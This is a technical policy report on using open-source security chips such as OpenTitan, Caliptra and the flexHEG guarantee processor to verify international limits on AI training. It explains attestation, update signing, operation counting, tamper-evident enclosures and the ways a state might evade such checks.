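# Open-source secure hardware as a basis for AI verification chips

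## What a verification chip must do and what it means to audit one

A verification chip measures or records what AI hardware does and reports it in a form that another party can check. Researchers have proposed using such chips to police an international agreement on AI, much as radiation detectors and seals are used in nuclear arms control. Much of the technology has not yet been built or seriously tested. Open-source chips, whose designs anyone may read and reuse, are a natural place to start because both sides of an agreement could study the same design files before either relied on the chip.

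Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train an AI model above a certain size. Either country could break the agreement using chips in its own data centres, which sometimes hold a hundred thousand or more. The same chips normally serve ordinary customers. Satellite pictures of the building, or even a count of the chips inside, would not show whether they were being used to train a prohibited model, so each government would want evidence from inside the other's machines.

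The two governments have so far agreed on much less. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November their leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither step limits training, but draft treaties that would do so already exist. One of them, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has an article on verifying how chips are used. It requires owners to switch off AI hardware where the available methods cannot give enough assurance, with inspectors or other approved mechanisms confirming that it stays off. Because this fallback would be very expensive, even a reluctant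 state has some reason to want a chip that both sides trust.

### One chip, two suspicious parties

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, calls the party whose hardware is being checked the prover and the party that wants assurance the verifier. In a treaty between equals, each state is the prover for its own hardware and the verifier for other states' hardware. Nuclear specialists, who call the two parties the host and the monitor, have worked on the same arrangement for decades and have names for what each party needs.

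Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, written at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, defines authentication as the process by which the verifier gains confidence that the equipment gives correct and complete data. It defines certification as the process by which the prover gains confidence that the equipment is safe to have in its facilities and will not reveal sensitive information outside the agreement. For an AI data centre, that information would include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets the same two requirements for a device that monitors a data centre's network traffic. The prover must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in that traffic, and the verifier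 must not be able to extract the prover's proprietary information through the device.

A chip supplied by either side fails one of the two demands. If the prover supplies it, it could contain a hidden circuit that reports that the cluster is doing customer service while it trains a forbidden model. If the verifier supplies it, the prover has a rival's electronics next to its most valuable secrets, and the chip could leak them a few bits at a time through the exact timing of its regular reports. Buying the chip on the open market does not solve this problem. Under Brotz's rule, the supplier is whichever party last had sole control of the equipment, so a chip that the prover bought from a shop and kept until the inspectors arrived counts as the prover's.

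Brotz reduces both demands to one requirement, that the equipment perform the agreed functions and have no others. The second part is much harder to verify. Engineers can show by testing that a chip performs the agreed functions, but no practical number of tests will rule out a circuit that activates only on one secret input. To rule out extra functions, someone has to account for everything in the chip, which is the best argument for publishing its design.

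Brotz also proposes a procedure for this accounting. The parties first agree on written requirements, then compare the output of each development stage with the trusted output of the previous one. Where a trusted copy already exists, they can compare the two bit for bit, which leaves almost no doubt. When the form changes between stages, as it does several times before a chip design reaches the factory, inspectors can only check that the two versions function the same way, and some doubt remains even after a pass.

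### From source code to silicon

Engineers write a digital chip as RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes the values the chip stores and how they change at each tick of its clock. A synthesis program translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The program picks the gates from a standard cell library, a catalogue of ready-drawn gates for one particular manufacturing process. Another program checks that the netlist still behaves like the RTL. Engineers add circuits for testing the finished chip. Placement and routing software then arranges everything into the layout, the geometric drawing of the chip. Most design firms own no factory, so they send the layout to a foundry. The foundry turns it into masks, the stencils for printing each layer of the chip, and makes the silicon, which then goes to packaging.

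A hardware Trojan is a malicious change hidden in a chip's circuitry, and someone could insert one at any step of design or manufacture. The designer can write one into the RTL or buy a block that already contains one. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) describes how a compromised synthesis tool could insert hidden logic, which would survive if the attacker had also compromised the checking step. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible attackers after the design is finished: someone who intercepts the layout file, a rogue engineer at the foundry, or the foundry itself. After that, a packager could put a different piece of silicon in the package.

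Dorschel and colleagues think that, before the masks are made, one person with access to the files could make such a change by swapping one library cell for another, and that normal production would carry the swap through unnoticed. But an industry interviewee told Baker and colleagues that altering the masks of an existing chip needs several sign-offs and leaves a paper trail, and that many people in the company would notice by default. Such controls protect a company against its own staff, but they are much less useful to a verifier who suspects that the host country's government ordered the change.

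A software buyer can sometimes recompile the published source and compare the result with the delivered program. Doing the same for a chip is harder. Baker and colleagues note that design tools may give different results from one run to the next, and that a modern design can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which concluded that no single technique for checking design and fabrication gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary.

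"Open source" normally means that the RTL and some or all of the firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) are public, but not everything needed to make the chip. lowRISC, the British non-profit company that maintains the open security chip OpenTitan, says in *OpenTitan* that manufacturing it also requires analogue blocks such as the entropy source, foundry blocks such as memories and power circuits, and vendor-specific software, and that these are typically closed. OpenTitan's *How we work* adds that the project cannot publish some code related to design tools, foundry processes and cell libraries. Open design tools exist, including Yosys for synthesis and OpenLane for the whole route from RTL to layout, but Hashmat and colleagues found that attackers can get in through the outside software these tools depend on.

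In bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*, the engineer Bunnie Huang defends the closed parts of a mostly open security chip made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Everything on the chip that can compute on data is public. The closed parts include the internal bus framework, the USB circuitry, the voltage regulators and the input and output pads. Huang regards them all as "wires" because what goes in at one end should come out at the other, and a tester can check that from outside. He concedes that this cannot definitively rule out a back door, and expects a competitive, fully open alternative to take perhaps more than a decade.

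The argument is reasonable for a bus or a pad, but not for everything on lowRISC's list. An entropy source, the circuit that turns physical noise into random numbers, has no input to compare with its output. A rigged one could emit numbers that pass every statistical test but that its maker can predict, which would compromise any secret key drawn from them.

### Boot, measurement and attestation

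Even a chip with trustworthy hardware is only as trustworthy as the firmware it runs, so the verifier needs to check remotely which firmware is running. The root of trust makes this possible. It is the small piece of hardware and fixed code on which all of a device's other security claims depend. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin et al., 2026), a study of flaws in roots of trust, describes their two main jobs.

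The first is secure boot. When the chip powers up, code in read-only memory checks a digital signature on the next piece of firmware against a public key fixed in the hardware, and runs that firmware only if the signature is valid. Each stage then checks the next. Whoever holds the signing key therefore decides which firmware the chip will run. The key holder is usually the hardware vendor, but Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to pass this authority to a verifier.

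The other job is attestation, a signed statement by a device about which hardware and software it is running. It builds on measured boot, in which each stage computes a hash of the next before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if the file changes at all. A common scheme for turning the fingerprint into a key is DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, which an industry body specifies in Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024). Each chip holds a Unique Device Secret, or UDS, that only the DICE can read. At start-up the DICE hashes the first piece of firmware, here FMC (First Measured Code), and mixes the hash with the secret to make a Compound Device Identifier, or CDI:

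CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

H is the hash function, and HMAC is a standard way of hashing a message together with a secret key. The function runs in one direction only, so nobody can work back from the CDI to the UDS. (The specification also allows a plain hash of the two values joined together, H(UDS || H(FMC)), which protects the secret somewhat less well.)

Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE* fills in the rest of the procedure:

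1. The DICE measures the firmware and computes the CDI.
2. It derives a pair of keys, one private and one public, from the UDS. The manufacturer or another outside authority certifies the public key during production.
3. It locks the UDS until the next restart.
4. It derives a second pair of keys from the CDI.
5. With the UDS-derived private key it signs a certificate for the new public key. The certificate also carries the measurements.
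6. It destroys the UDS-derived private key and hands over to the firmware, along with the CDI and the certificate.

To check the chip, the verifier sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its CDI-derived private key and returns the signature with its certificates.

As a toy example, suppose the approved firmware is the five letters "hello" and the prover changes one byte, so that the chip runs "Hello". Suppose the prover also controls the vendor's signing key, so the changed firmware passes secure boot. Under the common hash function SHA-256, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The UDS has not changed, but HMAC(UDS, 2cf24dba…) and HMAC(UDS, 185f8db3…) are unrelated numbers that give unrelated key pairs, A and B. The prover can now send the new certificate or try to pass off an old one.

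| Firmware running | Certificate sent | Fingerprint in certificate | Signature on the challenge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hello | for key A | 2cf24dba…, the approved one | valid under key A | accept |
| Hello | for key B | 185f8db3…, not approved | valid under key B | reject |
| Hello | old copy, for key A | 2cf24dba…, the approved one | made with key B, so invalid under key A | reject |

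The altered firmware cannot obtain key A, because the key can only be derived from the approved firmware and the secret together, and the secret becomes unreadable before any firmware runs.

This protection has two large gaps, and both matter more between rival states than between a company and its cloud provider. With open firmware, anyone can compute H(FMC), so the UDS is the only secret in the formula. Anyone who kept a copy of it could compute key A on a laptop and sign whatever reports they liked. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that the manufacturer or owner may know the UDS, depending on how it got into the chip. Pigweed's profile allows a factory to generate the UDS outside the chip as long as it destroys its copy, which a foreign government could hardly confirm. The profile also allows the chip to combine its own randomness with randomness from outside. That is better, but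 it may rely on an on-chip entropy source, which in OpenTitan is one of the closed blocks.

The DICE also does not measure itself. A manufacturer can build one that accepts updates, and the specification does not require those updates to change the CDI, so attestation can look the same before and after an update. Any remote check relies on some hardware that it cannot check, and an audit has to give the verifier a reason to trust that hardware.

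### Five audit questions

Baker and colleagues ask whether the makers of each layer of a verification system have disclosed its design, whether inspectors can confirm that the design is authentic, and whether experts have tested it for weaknesses. An audit of a verification chip must also ask two more questions, one about physical attack and one about the chip's connection to the AI hardware.

1. Openness: is the design published? Publication lets people look for flaws without removing any, and MacDonald and colleagues' AI agents found dozens of previously unknown security bugs in three open-source root-of-trust projects.
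2. Correctness: is the design free of exploitable flaws? Even a flawless set of files is no evidence about silicon that has since passed through a foundry.
3. Fabrication match: is the chip the published design? A faithful copy may still give up its secret to a prover who has it in a private building for years, with a laboratory next door.
4. Physical protection: does the chip resist tampering, or at least reveal it? An untouched chip is worthless if the AI hardware can do its work without passing through it.
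5. Binding: does the chip really observe the AI hardware? Baker and colleagues warn that a published root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not functionally part of it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap in physical protection between the attestation that cloud companies sell today and attestation that could withstand attack by a state that possesses the hardware.

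The candidates are OpenTitan, Caliptra, Sanctum, Keystone and CHERI, none of which was originally designed for treaty verification. The chipmaker Nuvoton already produces OpenTitan in quantity, and Google uses it in several products. Caliptra is a root of trust that chip designers build into data-centre processors, so it is the closest of the five to the hardware a treaty would cover. Both have been suggested as a basis for the guarantee processor, a proposed security chip that would oversee an AI accelerator. Sanctum and Keystone are research designs for enclaves, which are regions of memory and computation protected from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Both build on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. They are relevant because a verifier's program might have to run on a computer whose operating system belongs to the prover. CHERI is relevant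 mostly to correctness. It is a set of processor extensions that limits which memory each pointer in a program can reach, so that a common kind of programming mistake does less harm.

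## The flexHEG proposal: a guarantee processor built on an open root of trust

The guarantee processor is part of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or flexHEG, the most developed proposal for building an AI verification chip from open designs. David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, proposed the original idea. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a first design, and ARIA then commissioned a longer study. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering.

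Dalrymple first imagined a chip that would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself, without reporting to anyone. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues judge this infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot read its user's intentions, so it cannot tell whether someone searching for software flaws means to repair them or exploit them. No one could justify trusting such a device completely before it had been widely used, either. Petrie and colleagues expect early devices to need occasional physical inspections, and they treat automatic enforcement as optional.

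### The processor, the enclosure and the data path

In the basic design, each accelerator sits in a sealed box, the secure enclosure, with its memory and a much smaller chip called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor collects data about the accelerator's work, checks them against an agreed rule and signs a certificate with the result. The certificate could contain only a statement such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train", so the weights, data and code need not leave the building. The enclosure either shows that someone has opened it or reacts when someone tries. Petrie and Aarne keep the processor and enclosure independent because this simplifies the design, and because an agreement may need different parties to make them.

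The guarantee processor could monitor the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, built-in performance counters or power draw, but many of these readings pass through hardware that the prover may have altered. Petrie and Aarne address this with the interlock, a flexHEG component on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator, so the verifier can treat the accelerator as a black box. The interlock can also encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure. Because the guarantee processor controls the key exchange, it has a record of which machines are working together.

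An interlock has to keep up with the traffic, and the amount of traffic depends on where it sits. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 basic operations per byte. An H100, an Nvidia accelerator, can do 1.98 × 10^15 such operations a second, so

share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic to encrypt on an H100 | Gigabytes per second | Share of computing power |
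|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 | about 11% |
| Between neighbouring accelerators (NVLink) | 900 | about 3% |
| To the wider network (PCIe) | 128 | about 0.5% |

These are order-of-magnitude figures, and they leave out delay. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published work has not yet addressed how passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would affect performance. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of roughly 1 to 2 per cent in typical conditions, 5 per cent if regulations required it and 20 per cent with high-level political support. Encrypting all memory traffic would probably need that high-level support.

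### Counting training operations across a cluster

A limit on the size of training runs usually means a limit on floating-point operations, or FLOPs, the individual arithmetic steps of the calculation. In a large run, thousands of accelerators pass results back and forth, and a simple running total would count the same work several times. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having every interlock keep a separate count for each accelerator that could have influenced its data:

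1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory. Its interlock creates a new session number and sets its own count to zero.
2. The interlock raises this count as its accelerator works.
3. When the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log. Where both logs list the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.

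The size of the run is the sum of the entries in the log. The first four rows of the table below follow Petrie and Aarne's example.

| Event | A's log | A's total | B's log | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A 2,000 | 2,000 | empty | 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A 2,000 | 2,000 | A 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B does 1,000 operations | A 2,000 | 2,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
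| B sends its result to A | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A does 500 more | A 2,500, B 1,000 | 3,500 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A sends its result to B | A 2,500, B 1,000 | 3,500 | A 2,500, B 1,000 | 3,500 |

With a single running total, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 in the fourth row and reported 5,000.

Each entry needs about 28 bytes, so the log for a million accelerators would be roughly 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange. That is fair for a one-gigabyte transfer, where the log adds 3 per cent, but the log would be far larger than a short message. They suggest that intermediate machines could summarise groups of accelerators if necessary.

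A prover could still cheat by stopping a run just below the limit, exporting the half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as training data with an operation count of zero. Petrie and Aarne propose two defences. An auditor could inspect incoming data and sign its hash, or the interlock could refuse data until someone proves that its hash existed some months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a delay of three months, a prover who wanted 10^27 operations would need ten runs with nine waits between them, which would take at least 27 months (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30). A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop several runs from secretly working in parallel.

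The second step is the weakest part of the scheme because the interlock has to measure how much work its own accelerator has done. It could use the accelerator's performance counters, scan the code or estimate from power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that firmware can access today's counters, which Nvidia built for debugging and not to resist tampering. If the local count is false, the interlocks' combined total will be wrong even if they add correctly. A verifier could instead assume that every accelerator runs at top speed whenever it is switched on, but this would overstate the work done by honest operators, since real workloads fall well short of top speed.

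### Who has to trust it, and who may change it

Four of Petrie and Aarne's 25 design requirements concern trust. The system must contain no back doors for surveillance or control, which mainly worry the prover, and no intentional flaws that would let insiders escape the rules, which mainly worry the verifier. Third parties must be able to verify that the system works as expected, and it must accept an update only when enough of the agreed parties have approved it.

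Publishing the design helps with the first three requirements but isn't enough to meet any of them. Petrie and Aarne warn that states subject to a treaty may take part in designing the hardware. A state could argue for an enclosure that is weak against one kind of laser, or an interlock whose circuits leak electrically under certain conditions, and reviewers might not recognise either flaw as deliberate.

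Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to raise confidence in the guarantee processor. Inspectors could compare the published design with scans of randomly selected chips. Engineers could run the checking logic on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can configure after manufacture, because their regular structure may be easier to inspect. Or each device could carry three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority. This protects against one dishonest manufacturer but not two. They also concede that a single compromised processor might still be able to sabotage the accelerator.

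The fourth requirement is meant to prevent any single key holder from controlling the firmware. A flexHEG device would hold the public keys of n parties. It would hash a proposed update, count the valid signatures from different parties and install the update only if there were at least k. With five parties and a threshold of four, any two parties can block an update, but one party alone cannot. More generally, b parties can block an update whenever b > n − k. If two rival states are the only parties, the threshold must be two, because otherwise either state could change the rules alone. With that threshold, however, either state could also delay an urgent security fix.

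Besides checking signatures, the device must refuse any update older than the version it runs, because an old update with a known flaw still has valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to change the list of signers or the threshold, so a majority of signers could permanently shut out the rest. They suggest requiring more signatures for changes to the whole system than for small adjustments.

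Whether owners must install updates depends on the agreement. If the chip only produces certificates, updates can be voluntary, because each certificate identifies the rules the chip applied. If the chip enforces rules, an owner could avoid a new rule by never installing it. Petrie and Aarne would therefore have the accelerator require a licence that expires, perhaps after three months, and that names the oldest acceptable version. A permanent fallback version would protect owners from increasingly strict rules, but nobody could patch a flaw in it without the owners' cooperation.

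### What OpenTitan and Caliptra would need

A guarantee processor can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and its maker can publish the design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues say an ideal design would start from scratch, but realistic ones should reuse existing technology. They recommend developing an open IP block (a ready-made circuit design that chipmakers can build into their products), possibly by extending OpenTitan or Caliptra. They also suggest, more ambitiously, that companies open up processors they already ship, such as the one that manages Nvidia's accelerators.

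flexHEG would need a good deal more than the secure boot and attestation that a root of trust provides. For a version built into a network card, Petrie and Aarne list a buffer on the data path, the ability to read the accelerator's memory directly, and encryption at 800 or 1,600 gigabits a second. The processor would also need enough permanent storage for months of logs. They estimate 10 to 40 person-years to design the block.

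They would also like it to match the speed of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, though they think less might do. This would let it repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations. If it rechecks one operation in 192, and the prover has falsified m of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (191/192)^m

The chance of catching at least one false operation is 41 per cent if there are 100 and 99.5 per cent if there are 1,000. A slow chip can therefore check a fast one, but only if the prover cannot predict the sample and the processor reads the accelerator's real memory.

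Writing the rule-checking logic would be another large job. Counting operations requires only a short log, but checking a rule about the type of training requires a compute graph, which records every operation and where its data came from. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would add 10 kilobytes a second to this record, so a cluster of 100,000 would add a gigabyte a second and the guarantee processors would have to split the analysis between them. Petrie and Aarne put the work at about 24 person-years for the description language and its tools, plus 4 for basic checks and 10 or more for sophisticated ones. Confirming from intercepted traffic that a cluster ran only its declared code is a closely related task, which Baker and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

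### An open chip can still be a decoy

A genuine OpenTitan block on an accelerator could still be a decoy of the kind Baker and colleagues warn about. Inspectors might take a chip apart and find that the block matches the published design gate for gate, and the block might boot approved firmware and sign valid certificates. None of these checks shows that the block is wired to the parts of the accelerator it is supposed to oversee. Attestation doesn't show this either, because it covers the firmware on the block and not the accelerator around it.

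Even if the block starts out properly connected, the prover could still falsify the data on its way to the block or disconnect the block later. It could also divert some accelerators from the supply chain before anyone fits a guarantee processor to them. Petrie and Aarne's three hardware options address these risks in different ways.

The integrated option puts the guarantee processor on the accelerator chip or on its circuit board. The on-chip version is the hardest to bypass. An attacker would struggle to alter signals that never leave the silicon, and nobody could divert unprotected accelerators because the factory prints both circuits with the same masks. However, a decoy is also hardest to spot on the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing only the dedicated blocks, which would leave the rest of the chip closed. To rule out a decoy, the verifier would have to trace the blocks' connections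 through a proprietary design with billions of transistors, probably with the manufacturer's help.

The retrofitted option adds a separate device to an existing accelerator, for example in a spare expansion slot. Inspectors can examine this device by itself, which is why Petrie and colleagues preferred a separate chip in 2024, especially for parties with little insight into how the accelerator was made. However, the device's connection to the accelerator is weaker. Petrie and Aarne note that a sophisticated prover might fake memory readings, because they pass through several other components before reaching the device. Nvidia's own security mode currently blocks outside devices from taking such readings at all. A prover could also unplug the device, so the enclosure has to hold it and the accelerator together.

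In a footnote, the 2024 report mentions cryptographic pairing as a possible remedy. Pairing would stop an accelerator from working without its particular guarantee processor, making stolen or diverted accelerators useless. However, the circuit that checks the pairing is inside the closed accelerator, so the verifier has to trust the accelerator's maker or inspect that circuit too. The report lists secure pairing among its open questions.

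The third option is to modify or replace the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Petrie and Aarne consider it the most promising component for outsiders to modify. Amazon already fits its own network cards in some Nvidia systems and uses such cards as a security boundary. The card is also the best solution to the decoy problem for a large training run, because accelerators in different racks have to exchange data. If the card is their only link, disconnecting it ends the run.

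In Nvidia's NVL72 system, the network card handles only traffic that enters or leaves the rack. The rack's 72 Blackwell accelerators communicate with each other over NVLink, and the processors that give them instructions sit on the same boards. The card is therefore not a full interlock, because a prover could do a good deal inside one rack without sending anything through it.

This gap hardly matters for a limit of 10^26 operations. At the H100's peak speed, 72 accelerators would need about 22 years to reach the limit, and much faster chips would still need years. The gap matters more for rules about small models or about what a model is learning. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables between racks, since Petrie and Aarne expect that cheaters might try to connect clusters that are supposed to be separate.

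Updating the firmware of processors already on the accelerator would be quicker than any of these. It would keep the advantage of signals that stay on the chip, but auditors would have to verify firmware running on proprietary hardware.

### Tamper evidence and tamper response

A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. Seals and cameras may be enough for this, and the enclosure probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. In a tamper-responsive enclosure, sensors such as a fine wire mesh in the walls detect an intrusion and immediately trigger a circuit that erases the keys or destroys the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne discuss capacitors that would burn out the chip with a voltage surge, microscopic switches that would permanently change its circuits, and nanothermite, a material that releases intense heat.

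Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is sufficient for an agreement that only verifies what states have done, because a state that breaks such an agreement wants to stay hidden and would have to tamper with many devices for a large training run. If a prover has opened 1 per cent of its enclosures and inspectors examine 300 at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one opened enclosure (1 − 0.99^300). The inspectors still have to recognise the damage, and Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals.

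An agreement that guarantees future behaviour needs tamper response. A state could openly abandon the agreement, break into the enclosures and assign thousands of specialists to remove the guarantee processors. An inspector's report would come too late, so an accelerator has to stop working before anyone can remove its guarantee processor. Even this would not constrain a major power forever, because a state with its own chip factories could build accelerators without flexHEG.

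To protect secrets, the enclosure must also respond to a break-in, since a thief may need only one device to steal a model's weights. It must erase its keys but does not need to destroy the accelerator.

A self-destruct mechanism creates a new danger for the prover, who would install it throughout its own data centres. The 2025 overview by Petrie and colleagues proposes keeping tamper detection and response entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger self-destruction remotely, though false alarms would still be expensive.

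Neither kind of enclosure exists in a form ready for AI accelerators. IBM and Private Machines sell small security devices with the highest American rating for physical protection. Researchers broke an older IBM model, but nobody has publicly broken the current devices. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best, at an unknown cost per device. An accelerator enclosure would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

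Repairs could also give a prover in a busy data centre regular excuses to open the enclosure. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, many of them caused by faulty hardware. Not every such fault would require opening an enclosure.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* favours tamper evidence as the standard for governance hardware, following the model of international nuclear inspections. That seems right for a first agreement between rivals, because the technology is simpler and neither side has to accept a device that can destroy its computers.

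### Timetable, money and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. The integrated option could not have met that date. They estimate that adding the hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that older accelerators would remain useful for the most advanced AI for a further 2.7 to 3.9 years. The whole process would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin serious work. Even if work had begun in April 2025, when the study appeared, the process would have finished between the end of 2028 and early 2033, and a start in December 2026 would move that to between mid-2030 and late 2034.

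Retrofitting is faster because it does not have to wait for old accelerators to go out of use. Petrie and Aarne think it could take 2 to 4 years if integration proves straightforward. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years before fitting it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a longer estimate for on-chip mechanisms, 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Aarne also co-wrote that estimate, so it is not an independent check on Petrie and Aarne's figures.

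Petrie and Aarne estimated that a serious outside effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. Baker and colleagues report that flexHEG research received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and that a 2025 announcement was expected to provide another $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms in general. Even if all of the expected money went to flexHEG, its total funding would be near the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's range.

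In August 2024 a team was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts, with open hardware and software, for less than $5,000 a unit. According to a report by Petrie and colleagues that month, it was a starting point for other researchers and was not meant to satisfy all the security requirements. By April 2025 a flexHEG prototype could measure an accelerator's power use in detail. These measurements are useful evidence about a workload, but a power meter does not control the data path, so it does not test the interlock.

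*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Samar Ansari, April 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. It places both certificates from a flexHEG device and on-chip counting of operations under "requires R&D", which it defines as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari also warns that concentrating enforcement in one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure.

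Requiring several governments to approve each large training run is "speculative", partly because nobody has settled what happens if one of them doesn't respond. Multi-party approval of firmware updates should be easier, because a late signature delays the update without stopping work in progress, unless a licence is about to expire. Physical inspection is the only verification mechanism that Ansari rates as deployable today, and early flexHEG devices would need it anyway.

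## OpenTitan: an open security chip in mass production

OpenTitan is one of the two open designs that Petrie and colleagues suggest extending into a guarantee processor, and customers can already buy it as a finished chip. Treaty inspectors would need to know how much of it they could use without changes.

Google started OpenTitan because it could not fully inspect the security chips it bought, a problem that a verifier would recognise. It had shipped devices with chips from outside vendors since 2009. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) describes these chips as black or grey boxes, because the vendors gave customers little or no access to the source code. By 2014, Google had concluded that it could get the assurance it wanted only from its own design.

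### From launch to Chromebooks

Google, lowRISC and several partners began work on OpenTitan in 2018 and announced it in November 2019. According to OpenTitan's timeline, engineers froze the RTL of the first chip, Earl Grey, in June 2023 and sent the design for manufacture that November. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company, started volume production in February 2025, and Chromebook laptops containing the chip went on sale in March 2026, two years and nine months after the RTL was frozen. A flaw found in the RTL during that time usually can't be fixed until the next generation of the chip.

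Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports that the project has more than 275 contributors and 29,200 recorded changes to the code, up from 2,500 changes at launch. The partners that Google named in 2025 are American, European and Taiwanese. None are from mainland China, although a Chinese agency can read every published file.

Data centres matter more than laptops for a treaty on AI. In March 2026, Google expected to bring the OpenTitan chip into its data centres by the end of the year. In a later account, the German research institute that tested the chip still described this as coming "soon". Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists OpenTitan among the open projects Google uses for its Titan security chips, but Google could be reusing only a few blocks of the design.

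Work on a successor has begun. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) describes a planned chip with better protection against future quantum computers, a newer manufacturing process and optional support for CHERI through CHERIoT-Ibex, a variant of the processor core. lowRISC expects design work to continue in public through the first half of 2027. If the engineers froze the RTL in June 2027 and worked at the same pace as before, products would arrive around March 2030. A government that wanted a change in this generation would have to ask for it fairly soon.

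### Inside Earl Grey

Earl Grey is a complete small computer. OpenTitan's datasheet lists a 32-bit processor core running at 100 megahertz, 1 megabyte of flash memory for firmware, 128 kilobytes of working memory and 32 kilobytes of ROM (read-only memory). The chip also has 2 kilobytes of one-time-programmable memory, or OTP, in which nobody can clear a bit once the factory has set it.

The processor core is Ibex, a small RISC-V design that began as Zero-riscy in the academic PULP project and that lowRISC now maintains. Of the specialised circuits around it, one encrypts data, two compute hashes, and another does the large-number arithmetic that public-key signatures require. A key manager derives secret keys and can pass them straight to these circuits, so the firmware can use a key without being able to read it.

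Much of the remaining circuitry defends against an attacker who has the chip in a laboratory. Such an attacker can use fault injection, in which a precisely timed laser pulse or dip in the supply voltage may make the processor skip the instruction that rejects a bad signature. The attacker can also use side-channel analysis, measuring the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it handles a key and working out the key from small variations.

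Two copies of the Ibex core execute the same instructions in lockstep, and a mismatch raises an alert, so an attacker has to cause the same error in both. The main clock is deliberately irregular and the core can insert dummy instructions, which makes it harder to aim a pulse at a particular step. The chip also scrambles the contents of its memories.

The firmware has similar defences. Programmers normally store "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, so a single flipped bit can turn "invalid signature" into "valid signature". MacDonald and colleagues point out that the early boot code uses two longer codes instead, written 0x739 and 0x1d4 in hexadecimal. In binary these are:

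true = 111 0011 1001

false = 001 1101 0100

The codes for true and false differ in eight of their eleven bits. To change one into the other, an attacker would have to flip exactly those eight bits. Flipping fewer gives a value that is neither true nor false.

When a circuit detects something wrong, it sends an alert to the alert handler. OpenTitan's chip specification describes a two-stage response. The firmware can first handle the problem as it would an ordinary interrupt. If the firmware doesn't respond, the alert handler acts without it, because the processor may be stuck or under attack.

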